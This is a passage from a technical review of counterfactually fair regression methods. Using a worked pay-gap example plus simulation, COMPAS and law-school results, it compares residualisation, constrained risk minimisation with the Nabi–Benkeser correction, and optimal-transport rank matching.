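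Ahrens and colleagues caution that the theory also requires the nuisance models' error to shrink fast enough as data accumulate. By a common benchmark, the error should more than halve when there is sixteen times as much data. Off-the-shelf tree methods with default settings may not meet this benchmark, and in one of their applications, different reasonable choices of model led to different conclusions. Fair regression is often easier, because when A has two values, the best nuisance model is a pair of group averages, which any sensible algorithm will estimate well. The choice of model matters more when A is numerical or defines many small groups.

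### Categorical, numerical and combined sensitive features

The sensitive feature A enters the procedure only as an input to the nuisance models, so it can take any form that a regression model accepts. An analyst can turn race into a set of yes-or-no columns, enter age as a number, or use race, sex and age together without changing the rest of the procedure.

Komiyama and Shimao (2017) had already done this with linear nuisance models in *Two-stage Algorithm for Fairness-aware Machine Learning*. They wanted a method for numerical features because most existing ones could not protect age, even though American law protects workers aged 40 and over from discrimination. However, a straight line can miss much of a numerical feature's influence. Suppose experience scores peak at age 45 and fall equally on both sides, and the staff's ages are spread evenly around 45. The best straight line is flat,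 so linear regression subtracts only a constant and the residuals still depend on age, whereas a random forest would capture the peak.

Additive separability allows sensitive features to interact with each other, and flexible models also help in that case. If managers favour white men by more than a bonus for men plus a bonus for white people, a nuisance model with one term for sex and one for race will leave part of that advantage in the residuals.

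Komiyama and Shimao let the analyst exempt "explanatory" features from the subtraction. Their example is working hours. Women in the Adult census data work fewer hours than men, so equalising predicted pay without accounting for hours would lower men's hourly rate below women's. But their method does not residualise Y. In the pay example, exempting experience leaves nothing to subtract, and a linear final model is again 31 + 4M, as under unawareness.

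The sensitive feature A can itself be an estimate. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) regresses the ordinary features on an estimated A and keeps the residuals. However, Rehill notes that measuring A poorly makes the correction too small. If a random tenth of the labels in the pay example are wrong, the subtraction removes only 64% of the difference in average experience between the true groups.

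### The hiring simulation

Rehill tested the method on an invented employer in an industry that white men have long dominated. The employer wants to predict a manager's rating of a graduate after one year, using the graduate's university grade and score on a problem-solving task at the interview. Each graduate has an unobserved ability, with mean 88 and standard deviation 4, and both scores favour some groups:

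grade = 0.1 × ability × (male + 1.29) + error

task score = 0.1 × ability × (male + 1.07) × (white + 1.07) + error

Here "male" and "white" are each 1 or 0. The manager's rating depends on age and both scores, with a bonus for men, a bonus for white people and a larger bonus for white men.

Rehill generated data for 7,000 graduates, using 5,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. The sensitive features were age, gender and race, and the base case was an 18-year-old white man. He used ten folds and fitted the nuisance and final models as random forests of 2,000 trees. The test cases belonged to no fold, so he averaged the nuisance predictions of all ten models for them.

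Since he had written the equations, he could also create counterfactual graduates. He took test cases from two groups, set their race and sex to white and male while keeping their ability the same, and compared the predictions before and after the change. The table shows the average difference, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Group | Rehill's method | Unawareness |
|---|---|---|
| Neither white nor male | 0.41 (3.68) | −12.74 (7.69) |
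| White women | −0.10 (3.15) | −8.90 (4.86) |

Under unawareness, someone who is neither white nor male gets a prediction almost 13 points lower than they would as a white man. Rehill's method removes nearly all of this gap on average, but individuals still have sizeable errors. If these errors are roughly normally distributed, about a third of this group have predictions more than 3.7 points too high or too low. Counterfactual fairness must hold for each person, so the standard deviation of the errors matters as much as their average.

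Part of that spread probably comes from the simulation's equations, which break the method's assumptions. The rating is a sum of terms, as the method requires, but in the grade and the task score, group membership multiplies ability instead of adding to it. Raising ability from 88 to 92 adds 1.7 points to a white man's task score and less than 0.5 to that of a woman who isn't white. Subtracting group averages does not correct this, so a talented woman who isn't white will tend to get a lower prediction than an equally talented white man, while the least able members of her group get higher predictions than equally able white men. These errors cancel in the average.

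The comparison also doesn't show how much machine learning contributed. Rehill's only baseline is unawareness, which nobody would expect to do well here. A linear regression with a term for each combination of race and gender would have been a more informative baseline, because it would also subtract the right group averages.

### Predicting law students' grades

For real data, Rehill used law student records from Scutari's *fairml* package. The task, which he calls "slightly bizarre", is to predict students' undergraduate grades mostly from later information, such as their law school rank and whether they passed the bar exam on the first attempt. The other predictors include LSAT score, family income, the school's prestige and full-time or part-time status.

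It is unclear whether he protected age. He introduces the task as protecting age, gender and race, but then names only gender and race as sensitive and lists age among the ordinary predictors. If he ran it that way, the method removed the part of age that race and gender predict and used the rest to predict grades, so a student's age could still change the prediction.

Average predictions were about equal across races and genders, and they varied less than under unawareness. Rehill could not compute counterfactual errors for real students, so he fitted a decision tree to the change in each student's prediction. Among Black students, those who were older, studied part-time or came from poorer families gained most. He explains that being Black strongly predicts these characteristics in the data, so the correction offsets more of their influence.

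### Equal averages and unequal distributions

Rehill derives from his assumptions that the average prediction is approximately the same in every group, E[Ŷ | A = a] ≈ E[Ŷ] for all a. He argues that the residuals are independent of A, so a prediction based on them must be too. But subtracting each group's average only makes the residuals' averages equal, while independence requires their whole distribution to be the same in every group. *Generalizing Orthogonalization for Models with Non-Linearities* (2024) points out that some dependence can remain in a related method.

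Suppose the residuals of experience have mean 0 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 2 in the other. A final model that squares the residual will predict 1 on average for the first group and 4 for the second. The guarantee then fails even for averages, although both nuisance models are perfect. Rehill allows any final model, including a random forest, which can approximate a square.

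A linear final model keeps the groups' average predictions equal, and Komiyama and Shimao mainly intended their method for linear models. But if the predictions are 30 + 3 × residual, their standard deviation is still 3 in the first group and 6 in the second. An employer who shortlists everyone with a prediction above 36 will take 2% of the first group and 16% of the second.

Komiyama and Shimao prove that, in large samples, the residuals are independent of A if the part of M that A does not explain is itself independent of A. The pay example satisfies this condition because U is independent of A by definition. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) gives another condition for linear regression, that the residuals and the sensitive feature are jointly normal. Age might come close to meeting this condition, but sex can't meet it because a feature with two values can't be normal.

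Full independence requires adjusting more than the average. In *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, Johndrow and Lum (2017) match ranks, so that someone at the 84th percentile of their own group gets the value at the 84th percentile of the whole population. This removes group differences in both average and spread. Adjusting each feature separately is not enough, because two features could still rise together in one group and move in opposite directions in the other, and a model that multiplies them would then give the two groups different average predictions. Johndrow and Lum therefore adjust the features in sequence, accounting for those already adjusted. After this adjustment, predictions of re-arrest on records from Broward County had nearly the same distribution for every race, with a small loss of accuracy.

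*Oblivious Data for Fairness with Kernels* (2020) subtracts each group's average and adds back the overall average, for the features and for a family of transformations of them. If the family includes the square and the groups are of equal size, the squared feature's group averages in the example, 1 and 4, both become 2.5. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) corrects the predictions after fitting, so that people with the same underlying characteristics have the same distribution of predictions in every group.

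### Trading fairness against accuracy

Removing everything that A explains can be expensive. *A Novel Regularization Approach to Fair ML* (2022) objects that replacing features with residuals may go too far towards fairness at the expense of usefulness. Rehill offers a compromise, which is to choose the model's parameters θ so as to minimise

(1 − λ) × L(Y, m(M; θ)) + λ × L(residual of Y, m(residual of M; θ)).

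L measures prediction error, m is the model, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Only accuracy on the original data counts when λ = 0, and only accuracy on the residuals counts when λ = 1.

Rehill does not test this. In the pay example, with squared error, a linear model and a separate intercept for each part, the slope is 4 at λ = 0, 3.67 at λ = 1/2 and 3 at λ = 1. He writes the model as a function of the ordinary features, so the slope multiplies raw experience, and the gap between the groups falls from 8 to 7.3 to 6. Even the "fairest" setting, λ = 1, gives 32 + 3M (up to a constant), which removes the direct effect but keeps the indirect one. If an analyst applied the slope to the residual of M instead, there would be no gap at any λ, and so no trade-off to make.

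*Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty* (2021) gives the analyst more predictable control. It keeps A and U as separate inputs, as Komiyama and colleagues did, and penalises the weight on A. In the pay example, that weight is the pay gap, so the analyst can reduce the gap from 10 to any value down to 0 while the slope on U stays at 3.

### Who gains and who loses

In both the simulation and the law school data, predictions vary less within groups under Rehill's method than under unawareness. He attributes this to replacing A's varying contribution with a constant. That can explain a narrower spread among women of different races, for example, but not among people who share every sensitive feature, for whom A's contribution was already constant. In the pay example, the spread among such people also shrinks, from a standard deviation of 4 to 3, because the predictions no longer use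 experience as a proxy for A.

Rehill worries that this penalises members of a marginalised group who have the characteristics of the advantaged one. He imagines a poorer Black student who had to sacrifice more than white classmates to reach an elite, mostly white law school. In the pay company, the equivalent is a woman with A = 0 and M = 2. Unawareness puts her at 39, 8 above its average for women, and Rehill's method puts her at 36, 6 above its average for women. But a man with the same experience goes from 39 to 30. She loses some of her lead over other women and gains a lead of 6 over him, so whether she is worse off depends on whom she is competing with.

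The procedure is also the same regardless of which group has historically been favoured. Women in the law school data had higher undergraduate grades than men, so the correction lowers their predictions relative to men's. Rehill questions whether that is fair when men outnumbered women in the sample and had long been the majority in the profession. If women needed better grades than men to get into law school, the correction would remove the evidence of that disadvantage.

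One remedy he considers is to give each person the higher of two predictions, his method's and the one under unawareness. The choice of base case is harmless in the original method, but under this rule it almost entirely determines the result in the pay example. With A = 0 as the base case, almost everyone with A = 1 keeps their unawareness prediction. The group averages are 31.1 and 39, and the gap of 7.9 is hardly smaller than the 8 that unawareness leaves. With A = 1 as the base case, both averages are about 40 and the gap is 0.1.

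Rehill has a different objection, that the rule favours groups whose predictions vary more. He proposes letting a group use its own base case where that is higher than the common one, so women in the law school data could keep their advantage. In the pay company, with A = 0 as the common base case, his alternative would also give men back their full 10, so he is right that someone has to decide which groups may use it.

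Rehill and Biddle argue that such corrections suit models that make decisions directly, but that models which inform a human decision-maker should describe the world as accurately as possible. They have in mind estimates of how much different people benefit from a government programme. If a linguistic minority benefits less because nobody offers the service in its language, equalising the estimates would hide the problem from the officials who could fix it. Similarly, a company that sets starting salaries by formula might want to use 30 + 3U, but a manager checking whether the company underpays women needs to see the gap of 10.

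## Setting an unfair causal effect to zero while fitting the regression

Rehill's method removes all of A's influence from the data before the analyst fits the final model. A company that objects to only part of that influence can instead choose which effect to forbid and look for the most accurate prediction in which that effect is zero. At the pay company, with A = 1 for men and A = 0 for women, the forbidden effect could be the total effect of 10 or just the direct effect of 4.

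Statisticians call this constrained risk minimisation, "risk" being their term for expected error. The analyst chooses the rule Ŷ, a function of A and the ordinary features, that minimises

E[(Y − Ŷ)²] subject to (effect of A on Ŷ) = 0.

The constraint applies only to predictions, so the direct effect on predicted pay can differ from the direct effect on actual pay, which stays at 4. To calculate the direct effect on predicted pay, we take the difference between the predictions for a man and a woman with the same experience, and average it over the distribution of experience among women.

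### The formula for squared error

For squared error, Nabi and Benkeser derive the solution as a correction to the ordinary prediction:

Ŷ_fair = Ŷ₀ − θ × D / E[D²].

Ŷ₀ is the best unconstrained prediction, which is 30 + 3M + 4A in the pay company, and θ is the forbidden effect of A on Ŷ₀. The gradient D differs from person to person and measures how strongly each person's prediction influences the effect. E[D²] is the mean of D² over the whole staff.

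The formula can be derived by considering a small group of similar people who make up a share s of the staff. Raising their predictions by c changes the effect by s × c × D and adds s × c² to the mean squared error. For the same added error, the effect changes more where D is large, so the correction that adds the least error makes each person's change proportional to their D. Changing each prediction by −θD/E[D²] alters the effect by −θ × E[D²]/E[D²] = −θ, as required, and adds θ²/E[D²] to the mean squared error.

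The total effect in the pay company is the easiest case. The gradient is 1/P(A = 1) = 2 for men and −1/P(A = 0) = −2 for women, so its mean square is 4. Each man's prediction falls by 10 × 2/4 = 5 and each woman's rises by 5, which gives everyone 35 + 3U. This is the earlier counterfactually fair prediction, and it keeps the company's average because the changes always average to zero. The two changes are the same size only because the company has as many men as women. If men were a tenth of the staff, each man's prediction would fall by 9 and each woman's would rise by 1.

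Nabi and Benkeser also have a version for yes-or-no outcomes, and both versions assume that the data can determine the forbidden effect.

### An average effect of 0.75

Nabi and Benkeser's own example has a confounder, X, which takes values evenly between −2 and 2. The probability that A = 1 is 1/(1 + e^−X), so it rises from 12% at X = −2 to 88% at X = 2. The best unconstrained prediction is

Ŷ₀ = 0.5 + 0.2X + 0.75A,

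and the company, say, forbids the whole effect of 0.75.

One way to remove the effect is to predict for everyone as if A = 0, using 0.5 + 0.2X. This lowers every prediction for people with A = 1 by 0.75, so the average prediction is too low. The mean squared change in the predictions is 0.75²/2 ≈ 0.28.

In the formula, the gradient is 1/P(A = 1 | X) for people with A = 1 and −1/P(A = 0 | X) for people with A = 0. It is largest in magnitude for people whose value of A is unusual given their X. Its mean square is the average of 2 + e^X + e^−X, which is about 5.63. The mean squared change is therefore 0.75²/5.63 = 0.10, roughly a third of the change under the obvious remedy.

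| X | Change if A = 1 | Change if A = 0 | Effect of A after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.12 | +0.15 | −0.52 |
| 0 | −0.27 | +0.27 | +0.22 |
| 2 | −0.15 | +1.12 | −0.52 |

The effect of A was 0.75 at every X. It is now positive for middle values of X and negative at both ends, and only its average is zero. That average depends on who is in the population. If later applicants all had an X between −1 and 1, the average effect would be 0.17. *Statistical learning for constrained functional parameters in infinite-dimensional models with applications* (Nabi, Hejazi and colleagues, 2024), which gives the general theory behind the formula, warns that a model can stop being fair when the mix of people shifts.

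In this example, the analyst could avoid the problem by predicting from X alone. A does not influence X, so A has no effect on the best such prediction at any value of X. Its mean squared change is 0.107, only slightly more than the formula's 0.100.

### The direct effect in the pay company

The savings are much larger, and much more troubling, when the pay company forbids only the direct effect. The gradient for a direct effect includes a ratio, which compares how common a person's experience is among women with how common it is in their own group. For women the ratio is 1 and the gradient is −2. For men it is

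D = 2 × (density of M among women) / (density of M among men) = 2e^(2 − 2M).

The mean square is 2 + 2e⁴, or about 111. The effect to remove is 4, so each person's prediction changes by −4/111 = −0.036 times their gradient. Every woman gains 0.07. The changes for men depend on their experience:

| Experience, M | Share of men with this much or less | Change for men | Men's prediction | Women's prediction | Gap at equal experience |
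|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | −0.01 | 39.99 | 36.07 | 3.92 |
| 1 | 16% | −0.07 | 36.93 | 33.07 | 3.86 |
| 0 | 2.3% | −0.53 | 33.47 | 30.07 | 3.40 |
| −1 | 0.13% | −3.93 | 27.07 | 27.07 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.003% | −29.02 | −1.02 | 24.07 | −25.10 |

The average direct effect is now exactly zero, but almost everyone's prediction has barely changed. A man with typical experience is predicted to earn 10 less per year than before (pay is in thousands), which is still 3,920 more than a woman with the same experience. The rule predicts a negative salary for the three men in 100,000 whose experience is −2 or less.

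This happens because the direct effect and the prediction error weight people differently. The direct effect averages over women's experience, and 16% of women have an experience below −1. The prediction error weights men at each experience level by how common they are, and hardly any men have so little experience. Drastically lowering the predictions for those few men therefore offsets the advantage of all the other men while barely reducing accuracy.

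The mean squared change is 16/111 = 0.14, compared with 4 for the rule 32 + 3M. The corrected rule still leaves a gap of 9.86 between the average man and the average woman, although its direct effect is 0 and its indirect effect is 6. These effects no longer add up to the total gap because the correction introduced an interaction between A and M. An auditor who averaged over men's experience instead of women's would report a direct effect of 3.86.

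### Average and individual fairness

Nabi and Benkeser describe the general pattern as a "blessing of positivity violations". Positivity is the requirement that every kind of person occurs with every value of A. Weak overlap between groups normally makes causal effects hard to estimate. Here it allows a fair regression with little loss of accuracy, because most of the correction can fall on a few people in the region of weak overlap. Nabi and Benkeser note that the correction will affect some groups much more than others, and they advise checking which groups are most affected.

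For the pay company, "blessing" seems the wrong word. The company could truthfully report an average direct effect of zero while favouring men over women at every level of experience above −1, which covers 84% of women. Kusner and colleagues rejected averaged criteria because opposite injustices can cancel out, and the formula makes them cancel in whatever way adds least to the prediction error. The burden of the correction also falls on people according to how rare they are, regardless of whether they benefited from discrimination.

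Nabi and Benkeser suggest constraints that hold at each value of the other features instead of on average. In the pay example, the direct effect must then be zero at every level of experience, so the prediction can depend only on M. The most accurate rule that meets this constraint is the "unaware" curve. Its mean squared change is about 1.8, thirteen times that of the averaged constraint, and the gap between the groups is still 8.2. A company that also wants to keep the indirect effect at 6, as under 32 + 3M, needs a further constraint.

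Relaxing the constraint doesn't help with this problem. Nabi, Hejazi and colleagues let the analyst tolerate an effect up to some limit. The method then leaves a prediction alone if it is already within the limit, and otherwise corrects it just enough to reach the limit. With a limit of 1 in the pay company, every change shrinks to three quarters of its size, but the same few men still bear most of the total change.

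### Estimating the correction

In practice, an analyst has to estimate every part of the formula. Ŷ₀ can come from any regression method. The gradient requires a model of the probability of A given the confounders and, if some mediators lie on permitted paths, a model of how those mediators are distributed. Nabi and Benkeser compare four ways of estimating θ, which work as follows for the direct effect in the pay company.

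- The plug-in estimator uses the fitted pay model and a model of women's experience. It averages the difference between the predictions for a man and a woman over that distribution.
- The weighted estimator needs no pay model. It multiplies each person's actual pay by their gradient and takes the average. A man with M = 2 gets a weight of 0.27 and a man with M = −1 gets 109, so one unusual salary can distort the result.
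- The alternative weighted estimator uses only the women on the payroll, and predicted instead of actual pay. Here it is simply the average, over those women, of what the model would predict for each of them as a man minus what it predicts for her as a woman.
- The triply robust estimator combines the other approaches. It has three ingredients: the model of A, the model of the permitted mediators, and the models of the outcome and the forbidden mediators taken together. In large samples it gives the right effect if any two of these are correct.

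The triply robust estimator can lead to the wrong correction despite its robustness, because it estimates the effect of A on actual pay, while the constraint concerns the fitted prediction. Suppose a poor pay model has a direct effect of 3 when the true effect is 4. If the estimator correctly gives 4, the analyst subtracts too much, and the corrected prediction has a direct effect of −1. The plug-in and alternative weighted estimators would give 3, the effect in the fitted model, so the corrected prediction would have no direct effect.

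Nabi and Benkeser's simulations support this. They generated 1,000 data sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,600 people, with two mediators and a forbidden effect of about 0.96. They measured the true error and the true remaining effect on a million further cases. When all the models were correct, every estimator approached the lowest possible error and an effect of zero, although the weighted one was less accurate and more variable in small samples.

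They then left an interaction out of the outcome model, so no estimator could reach the lowest possible error. The plug-in and alternative weighted estimators still brought the effect to about zero in large samples, but the weighted estimator did not. The results for the triply robust estimator were less clear, though the remaining effect seemed to settle above zero. When the model of A was wrong instead, the weighted estimator again did worst, and the plug-in controlled the effect better than the theory guarantees.

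A further test used up to 100 ordinary features, of which five mattered, and fitted all the models with the lasso (a regression that shrinks small coefficients to zero). The alternative weighted estimator did best at every sample size, closely followed by the plug-in, although Nabi and Benkeser had expected triple robustness to help in small samples. One of these two estimators is probably the best choice for an analyst who mainly wants to remove the forbidden effect.

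These results may not carry over to the pay company. The mediators in the simulations take only two values, which keeps the ratios in the gradient moderate, and the theory requires a bounded gradient. In the pay company, the gradient grows without bound as a man's experience falls. Half of the men's contribution to the mean square of 111 comes from men whose experience is below −2, and a payroll of a few thousand people will probably include no such men. The estimated mean square would then be far too low and the corrections too large.

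### Earlier methods

In 2018, Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser proposed setting path-specific effects to zero, before anyone had a simple formula for doing so. As Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019) describe the method in *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, the analyst fits a probability model to the whole data set by maximum likelihood while keeping the unfair effect within a tolerable range. The result is a "fair world", which is the distribution closest to the real one among those where the effect is acceptable.

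But new job applicants come from the real world, and nobody knows what features they would have had in the fair world. The 2018 method therefore averages over all the values the affected features might have taken. In the pay example, this could mean averaging over experience, the only ordinary feature. The optimisation is also hard, because the constraints are complicated and the software can return a poor solution.

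The 2019 paper eases both problems. It rewrites the model so that the unfair effect is a parameter, which standard software can fix at zero. It also fits the model to past employees and new applicants together, so it needs no averaging. However, the analyst has to refit the model whenever new applicants arrive.

Nabi, Hejazi and colleagues compared their approach with constrained maximum likelihood on the COMPAS records, using only Black and white defendants. They treated past convictions as a permitted mediator and estimated the direct effect of race on re-offending at 4.4 percentage points. Plečko and Bareinboim, who grouped defendants differently, estimated it at about zero, so the size of the correction depends heavily on earlier choices such as how to group defendants. Nabi, Hejazi and colleagues' approach ranked defendants more accurately than constrained maximum likelihood. It also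 left a direct effect of exactly zero in the test data, compared with 0.13 points for constrained maximum likelihood, though an exact zero in data not used for fitting probably reflects how Nabi, Hejazi and colleagues calculated the effect.

*Convex Fairness Constrained Model Using Causal Effect Estimators* (Ogura and Takeda, 2020) takes a simpler approach. It fits a linear regression that leaves A out, and constrains a weighted or doubly robust estimate of A's effect on the prediction to be zero. This constraint is linear in the coefficients, so the problem has a single best solution that is easy to compute. An older method sorted people into layers by their probability of having A = 1 and equalised the groups' averages within each layer, which fails when a layer contains only one group.

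Ogura and Takeda, like Komiyama and Shimao, let the analyst exempt "explanatory" features. For the pay company, exempting experience again gives 31 + 4M, because any prediction based only on experience already meets their constraint in large samples.

In *FADE*, Mishler and Kennedy (2021) combine existing and new predictors into a weighted sum. The analyst can minimise error under a limit on unfairness, minimise unfairness under a limit on error, or penalise unfairness to varying degrees. With penalties, a formula gives the weights directly, so the analyst can compare thousands of models quickly. Like the causal effects in Nabi and Benkeser's formula, their unfairness measures are weighted averages of predictions. But their counterfactual measures concern the outcome under a different decision, such as whether a defendant would re-offend if released. They explicitly set aside what would happen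 if A were different.

### More than two values of A

Nabi and Benkeser define the forbidden effect as a contrast between A = 1 and A = 0. An analyst with more than two groups must either drop some people, as in the COMPAS comparison, or merge groups. Merging can hide an effect completely. Suppose one minority earns 5 more than the majority because of discrimination, and another minority of the same size earns 5 less. Merging them into a single "minority" group gives an effect of zero, so the formula changes nothing.

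With several categories, the analyst needs one constraint for each group's contrast with a reference group. Five racial categories and two sexes, for example, make ten groups and nine constraints. The general theory of Nabi, Hejazi and colleagues allows this, although their worked examples all have two groups. For squared error, the correction becomes a weighted sum of the gradients, and the analyst finds the weights by solving a system of linear equations, one per constraint. Each gradient divides by the probability of belonging to a particular group, so the estimates become unstable when a group is small.

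Adding constraints doesn't make an averaged criterion fair to individuals either. In the pay company, the analyst could require the direct effect to average zero over women's experience and also over men's, which would answer the auditor's objection. The correction would then give large raises to a few exceptionally experienced women, in addition to the cuts for a few inexperienced men. Men would still be 3.7 ahead of women at M = 1.

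For a continuous feature such as age, the gradient would have to divide by the probability of an exact age, which is zero. In the general theory, the same formula works for any constraint that is a weighted average of predictions, so we can instead require predictions to have an average slope of zero with respect to age. Suppose age is normally distributed with mean 45 and standard deviation 10, is independent of the other features, and each year of age adds 0.2 to predicted pay. The gradient is (age − 45)/100, its mean square is 1/100, and the correction is −0.2 × (age − 45). This lowers a 55-year-old's prediction by 2 and raises a 35-year-old's by 2, so predictions no longer depend on age.

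That works because the effect of age is linear. If predicted pay rises until 45 and falls symmetrically afterwards, the average slope is already zero, so the formula leaves the whole pattern in place. To remove it, the analyst would have to constrain contrasts between many pairs of ages, which Edström and colleagues consider impractical.

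## Handling categorical sensitive features by aligning groups

The rule that brought the pay company's average direct effect to zero still put men ahead of women at most levels of experience, because opposite differences at other levels cancelled these out. An analyst can prevent this by requiring demographic parity among people of equal ability. Optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement, can meet this requirement while changing the predictions as little as possible. It suits categorical features such as race or sex because it compares groups.

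### Matching people of equal rank

Suppose the pay company's model also uses features that depend partly on luck, so that people of the same sex and ability get different predictions. Three men and three women all have the same ability, but the men's predictions are 40, 50 and 60, and the women's are 30, 40 and 50. To turn the women's distribution into the men's, we have to decide which woman moves to which value. If we want to minimize the total squared distance, we match people of equal rank, so 30 moves to 40, 40 to 50 and 50 to 60, for a total of 300. Leaving the middle woman at 40 and moving 30 to 50 and 50 to 60 would give a total of 500.

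For a single number, such as a prediction, matching by rank is always the cheapest way. If F₀ and F₁ are the cumulative distributions of the women's and men's predictions, a woman's prediction y moves to

T(y) = F₁⁻¹(F₀(y)).

F₀(y) is the share of women with a prediction of y or less, and F₁⁻¹ maps that share to the prediction at the same quantile among men.

A fair regression can let both groups move. The smallest total change comes from averaging the two predictions at each rank:

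| Rank | Men before | Women before | Both after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 40 | 30 | 35 |
| Middle | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| Highest | 60 | 50 | 55 |

Each prediction changes by 5, so the mean squared change is 25. Giving the women the men's predictions would change half the predictions by 10, for a mean squared change of 50. When the groups differ in size, the common values are averages weighted by each group's share of the population. If three quarters of these people were men, the common values would be 37.5, 47.5 and 57.5.

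### Parity at each level of ability

The kind of fairness we get depends on whom we rank together. Wasserstein fair regression, an earlier method, ranks each person against their entire group, which gives demographic parity. Generali Lince and colleagues, in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, rank people only against members of their group with the same latent ability, U.

They assume that U is independent of A, that A, U and chance together produce a person's features, and that an analyst can recover U from the features and A. Their example is a student whose homework reflects ability, gender and accidents such as a distracting neighbour. For the counterfactual they keep the student's ability, change the gender and draw new accidents. The counterfactual predictions for a woman of ability u then have the same distribution as the actual predictions for men of ability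 u. Counterfactual fairness requires this to match the distribution for women of ability u, so it amounts to demographic parity within each level of ability:

P(Ŷ ≤ y | U = u, A = a) = P(Ŷ ≤ y | U = u, A = a′) for all y, u, a and a′.

The most accurate prediction that satisfies this is the rank average from the table, computed separately at each ability:

Ŷ_fair = Σ w_a′ × F⁻¹_a′,u(F_a,u(Ŷ₀)).

Ŷ₀ is the best unconstrained prediction, the sum runs over all groups a′, and w_a′ is the share of the population in group a′. In the original pay company, luck doesn't affect the features, so at each ability level there is only one prediction for women, 30 + 3U, and one for men, 40 + 3U. Their average is 35 + 3U, which is the earlier counterfactually fair rule.

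The correction can be applied to any fitted model, including one bought from a vendor, without refitting it. It requires a sample with features and sensitive features, but not outcomes. Like Rehill's method, it also requires the value of A for every new person.

### Intervals of ability and small groups

Ability is continuous, so few people share the same value. Generali Lince and colleagues therefore divide ability into intervals and match ranks within each one. Wide intervals mix people of different ability, while narrow ones contain too few people to rank reliably.

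Small groups are the first to run short of data. With 8,000 people and 20 intervals, each interval has about 400 people, but a group that makes up 1% of the population has only 80 members, about four per interval. The method uses half of them to estimate ranks and the other half to estimate the value at each rank, so each step relies on about two people per interval. In their experiments, Generali Lince and colleagues typically kept at least ten people from each group in every interval, which would allow this group at most eight intervals.

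They also shrank a minority's share in synthetic data to see when the method would fail. Unfairness stayed close to zero until the share fell below 5%, then jumped. The overall prediction error fell at the same time because the majority increasingly determined it, so the error alone would not have revealed the problem.

The measure of unfairness can also make this problem hard to see. It is the average squared distance between each group's predictions and the common distribution at the same ability, weighted by group size. A gap of 10 between two groups gives an unfairness of 25 when they are equally large, but 0.99 when one of them is 1% of the population. A low average is therefore weak evidence that a small group is treated fairly, and an analyst should report each group separately.

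### Why more data helps slowly

The 20 intervals in the example come from a rule of thumb: take the cube root of the number of people, n. Leaving out constants, the error from mixing abilities is about 1/L with L intervals. The error from estimating the distributions is about √(L/n), since each interval has n/L people. For 8,000 people:

| Intervals | Error from mixing abilities | Error from small samples |
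|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.071 |

The two errors balance when L is n^(1/3), and both then shrink as n^(−1/3). Halving the unfairness therefore takes eight times as much data, whereas halving the error of an ordinary average takes four times as much. The paper's exact rule also includes a logarithm. It gives more intervals when predictions change quickly with ability and fewer when there are more groups.

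Generali Lince and colleagues prove that no method can approach the best fair prediction at a faster rate if we know only that predictions are bounded and continuous and that their distribution changes smoothly with ability. Their proof constructs a hard case in which predictions at every ability fall into a low cluster and a high cluster. Half of the men are in each cluster, but the share of women who are in the high cluster fluctuates around one half as ability rises. A fair rule has to move the right share of women between clusters at each ability.

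With 20 bands of ability and 200 men and 200 women in each, smoothness limits the wobble in a band to about 1/20, or 5 percentage points, while the estimate of the women's share has a standard error of 3.5 points. Any method will therefore often misjudge whether a wobble goes up or down, and each person it moves wrongly is off by the full distance between the clusters. Wobbles would be easier to detect in wider bands and too small to matter much in narrower ones.

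This is a worst case, and unfairness fell much faster in the paper's synthetic data. The guarantee is of little practical use at ordinary sample sizes. With two equal groups and a moderate smoothness constant of 1, it takes about 2.6 million people before the proven limit on unfairness drops below the largest possible value.

### Results on synthetic and law school data

The main experiments compare the method with two baselines, Wasserstein fair regression and Kusner and colleagues' level 2 approach, which predicts from estimated ability alone. In the synthetic data, ability is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The single biased feature equals luck plus ability in one group and luck minus ability in the other, and the outcome almost equals that feature.

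| Method | Root mean squared error | Unfairness at equal ability | Unfairness overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.006 | 0.330 | 0.243 |
| Ability alone | 0.642 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Ranks within the whole group | 0.495 | 0.083 | 0.000 |
| Ranks at equal ability | 0.585 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

For two people from different groups, both with an ability of 0.9 and average luck, the unconstrained model predicts 0.9 and −0.9. Ranking within the whole group removes only the difference between the group averages, so the predictions are still 0.4 and −0.4. Ranking at equal ability gives both people 0. The third row therefore satisfies demographic parity even though people of equal ability still get very different predictions.

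The fair prediction in the last row consists only of luck, because the opposite effects of ability in the two groups cancel out. It performs better than prediction from ability alone because luck influences the outcome here. Counterfactual fairness does not settle whether an employer or a school should reward luck.

Using real data, Generali Lince and colleagues predicted the first-year grades of Black and white law students. They estimated ability with Kusner and colleagues' causal model and, separately, with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each student's data into one number and learns to reconstruct the data from it. All figures are relative to an unconstrained model, which scores 1.

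| Ability estimate | Method | Error | Unfairness at equal ability | Unfairness overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Ability alone | 1.086 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Causal model | Ranks within the whole group | 1.052 | 0.088 | 0.005 |
| Causal model | Ranks at equal ability | 1.054 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Autoencoder | Ability alone | 1.003 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Autoencoder | Ranks within the whole group | 1.024 | 16.6 | 0.007 |
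| Autoencoder | Ranks at equal ability | 1.002 | 0.20 | 0.77 |

With the causal model, the new method is almost as accurate as ranking within the whole group and has a tenth of the unfairness among students of equal ability. However, the causal model inferred each student's ability partly from the first-year grade, which no admissions office would have.

In the autoencoder run, the method left 77% of the overall unfairness between Black and white students, although the paper describes it as stable. The autoencoder's estimate of ability itself contained information about race, so the method corrected little and the error hardly rose. The 16.6 figure looks worse than it is, because the unconstrained model's unfairness at equal ability was only 0.0005 in that run. When the researchers penalised the autoencoder for differences between the races, the method reduced the overall unfairness to 1%,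 with an error of 1.027.

### Keeping part of the unfairness

A company may not want to pay the full price in accuracy. If it is willing to keep a share α of the original unfairness, the most accurate prediction is a mixture:

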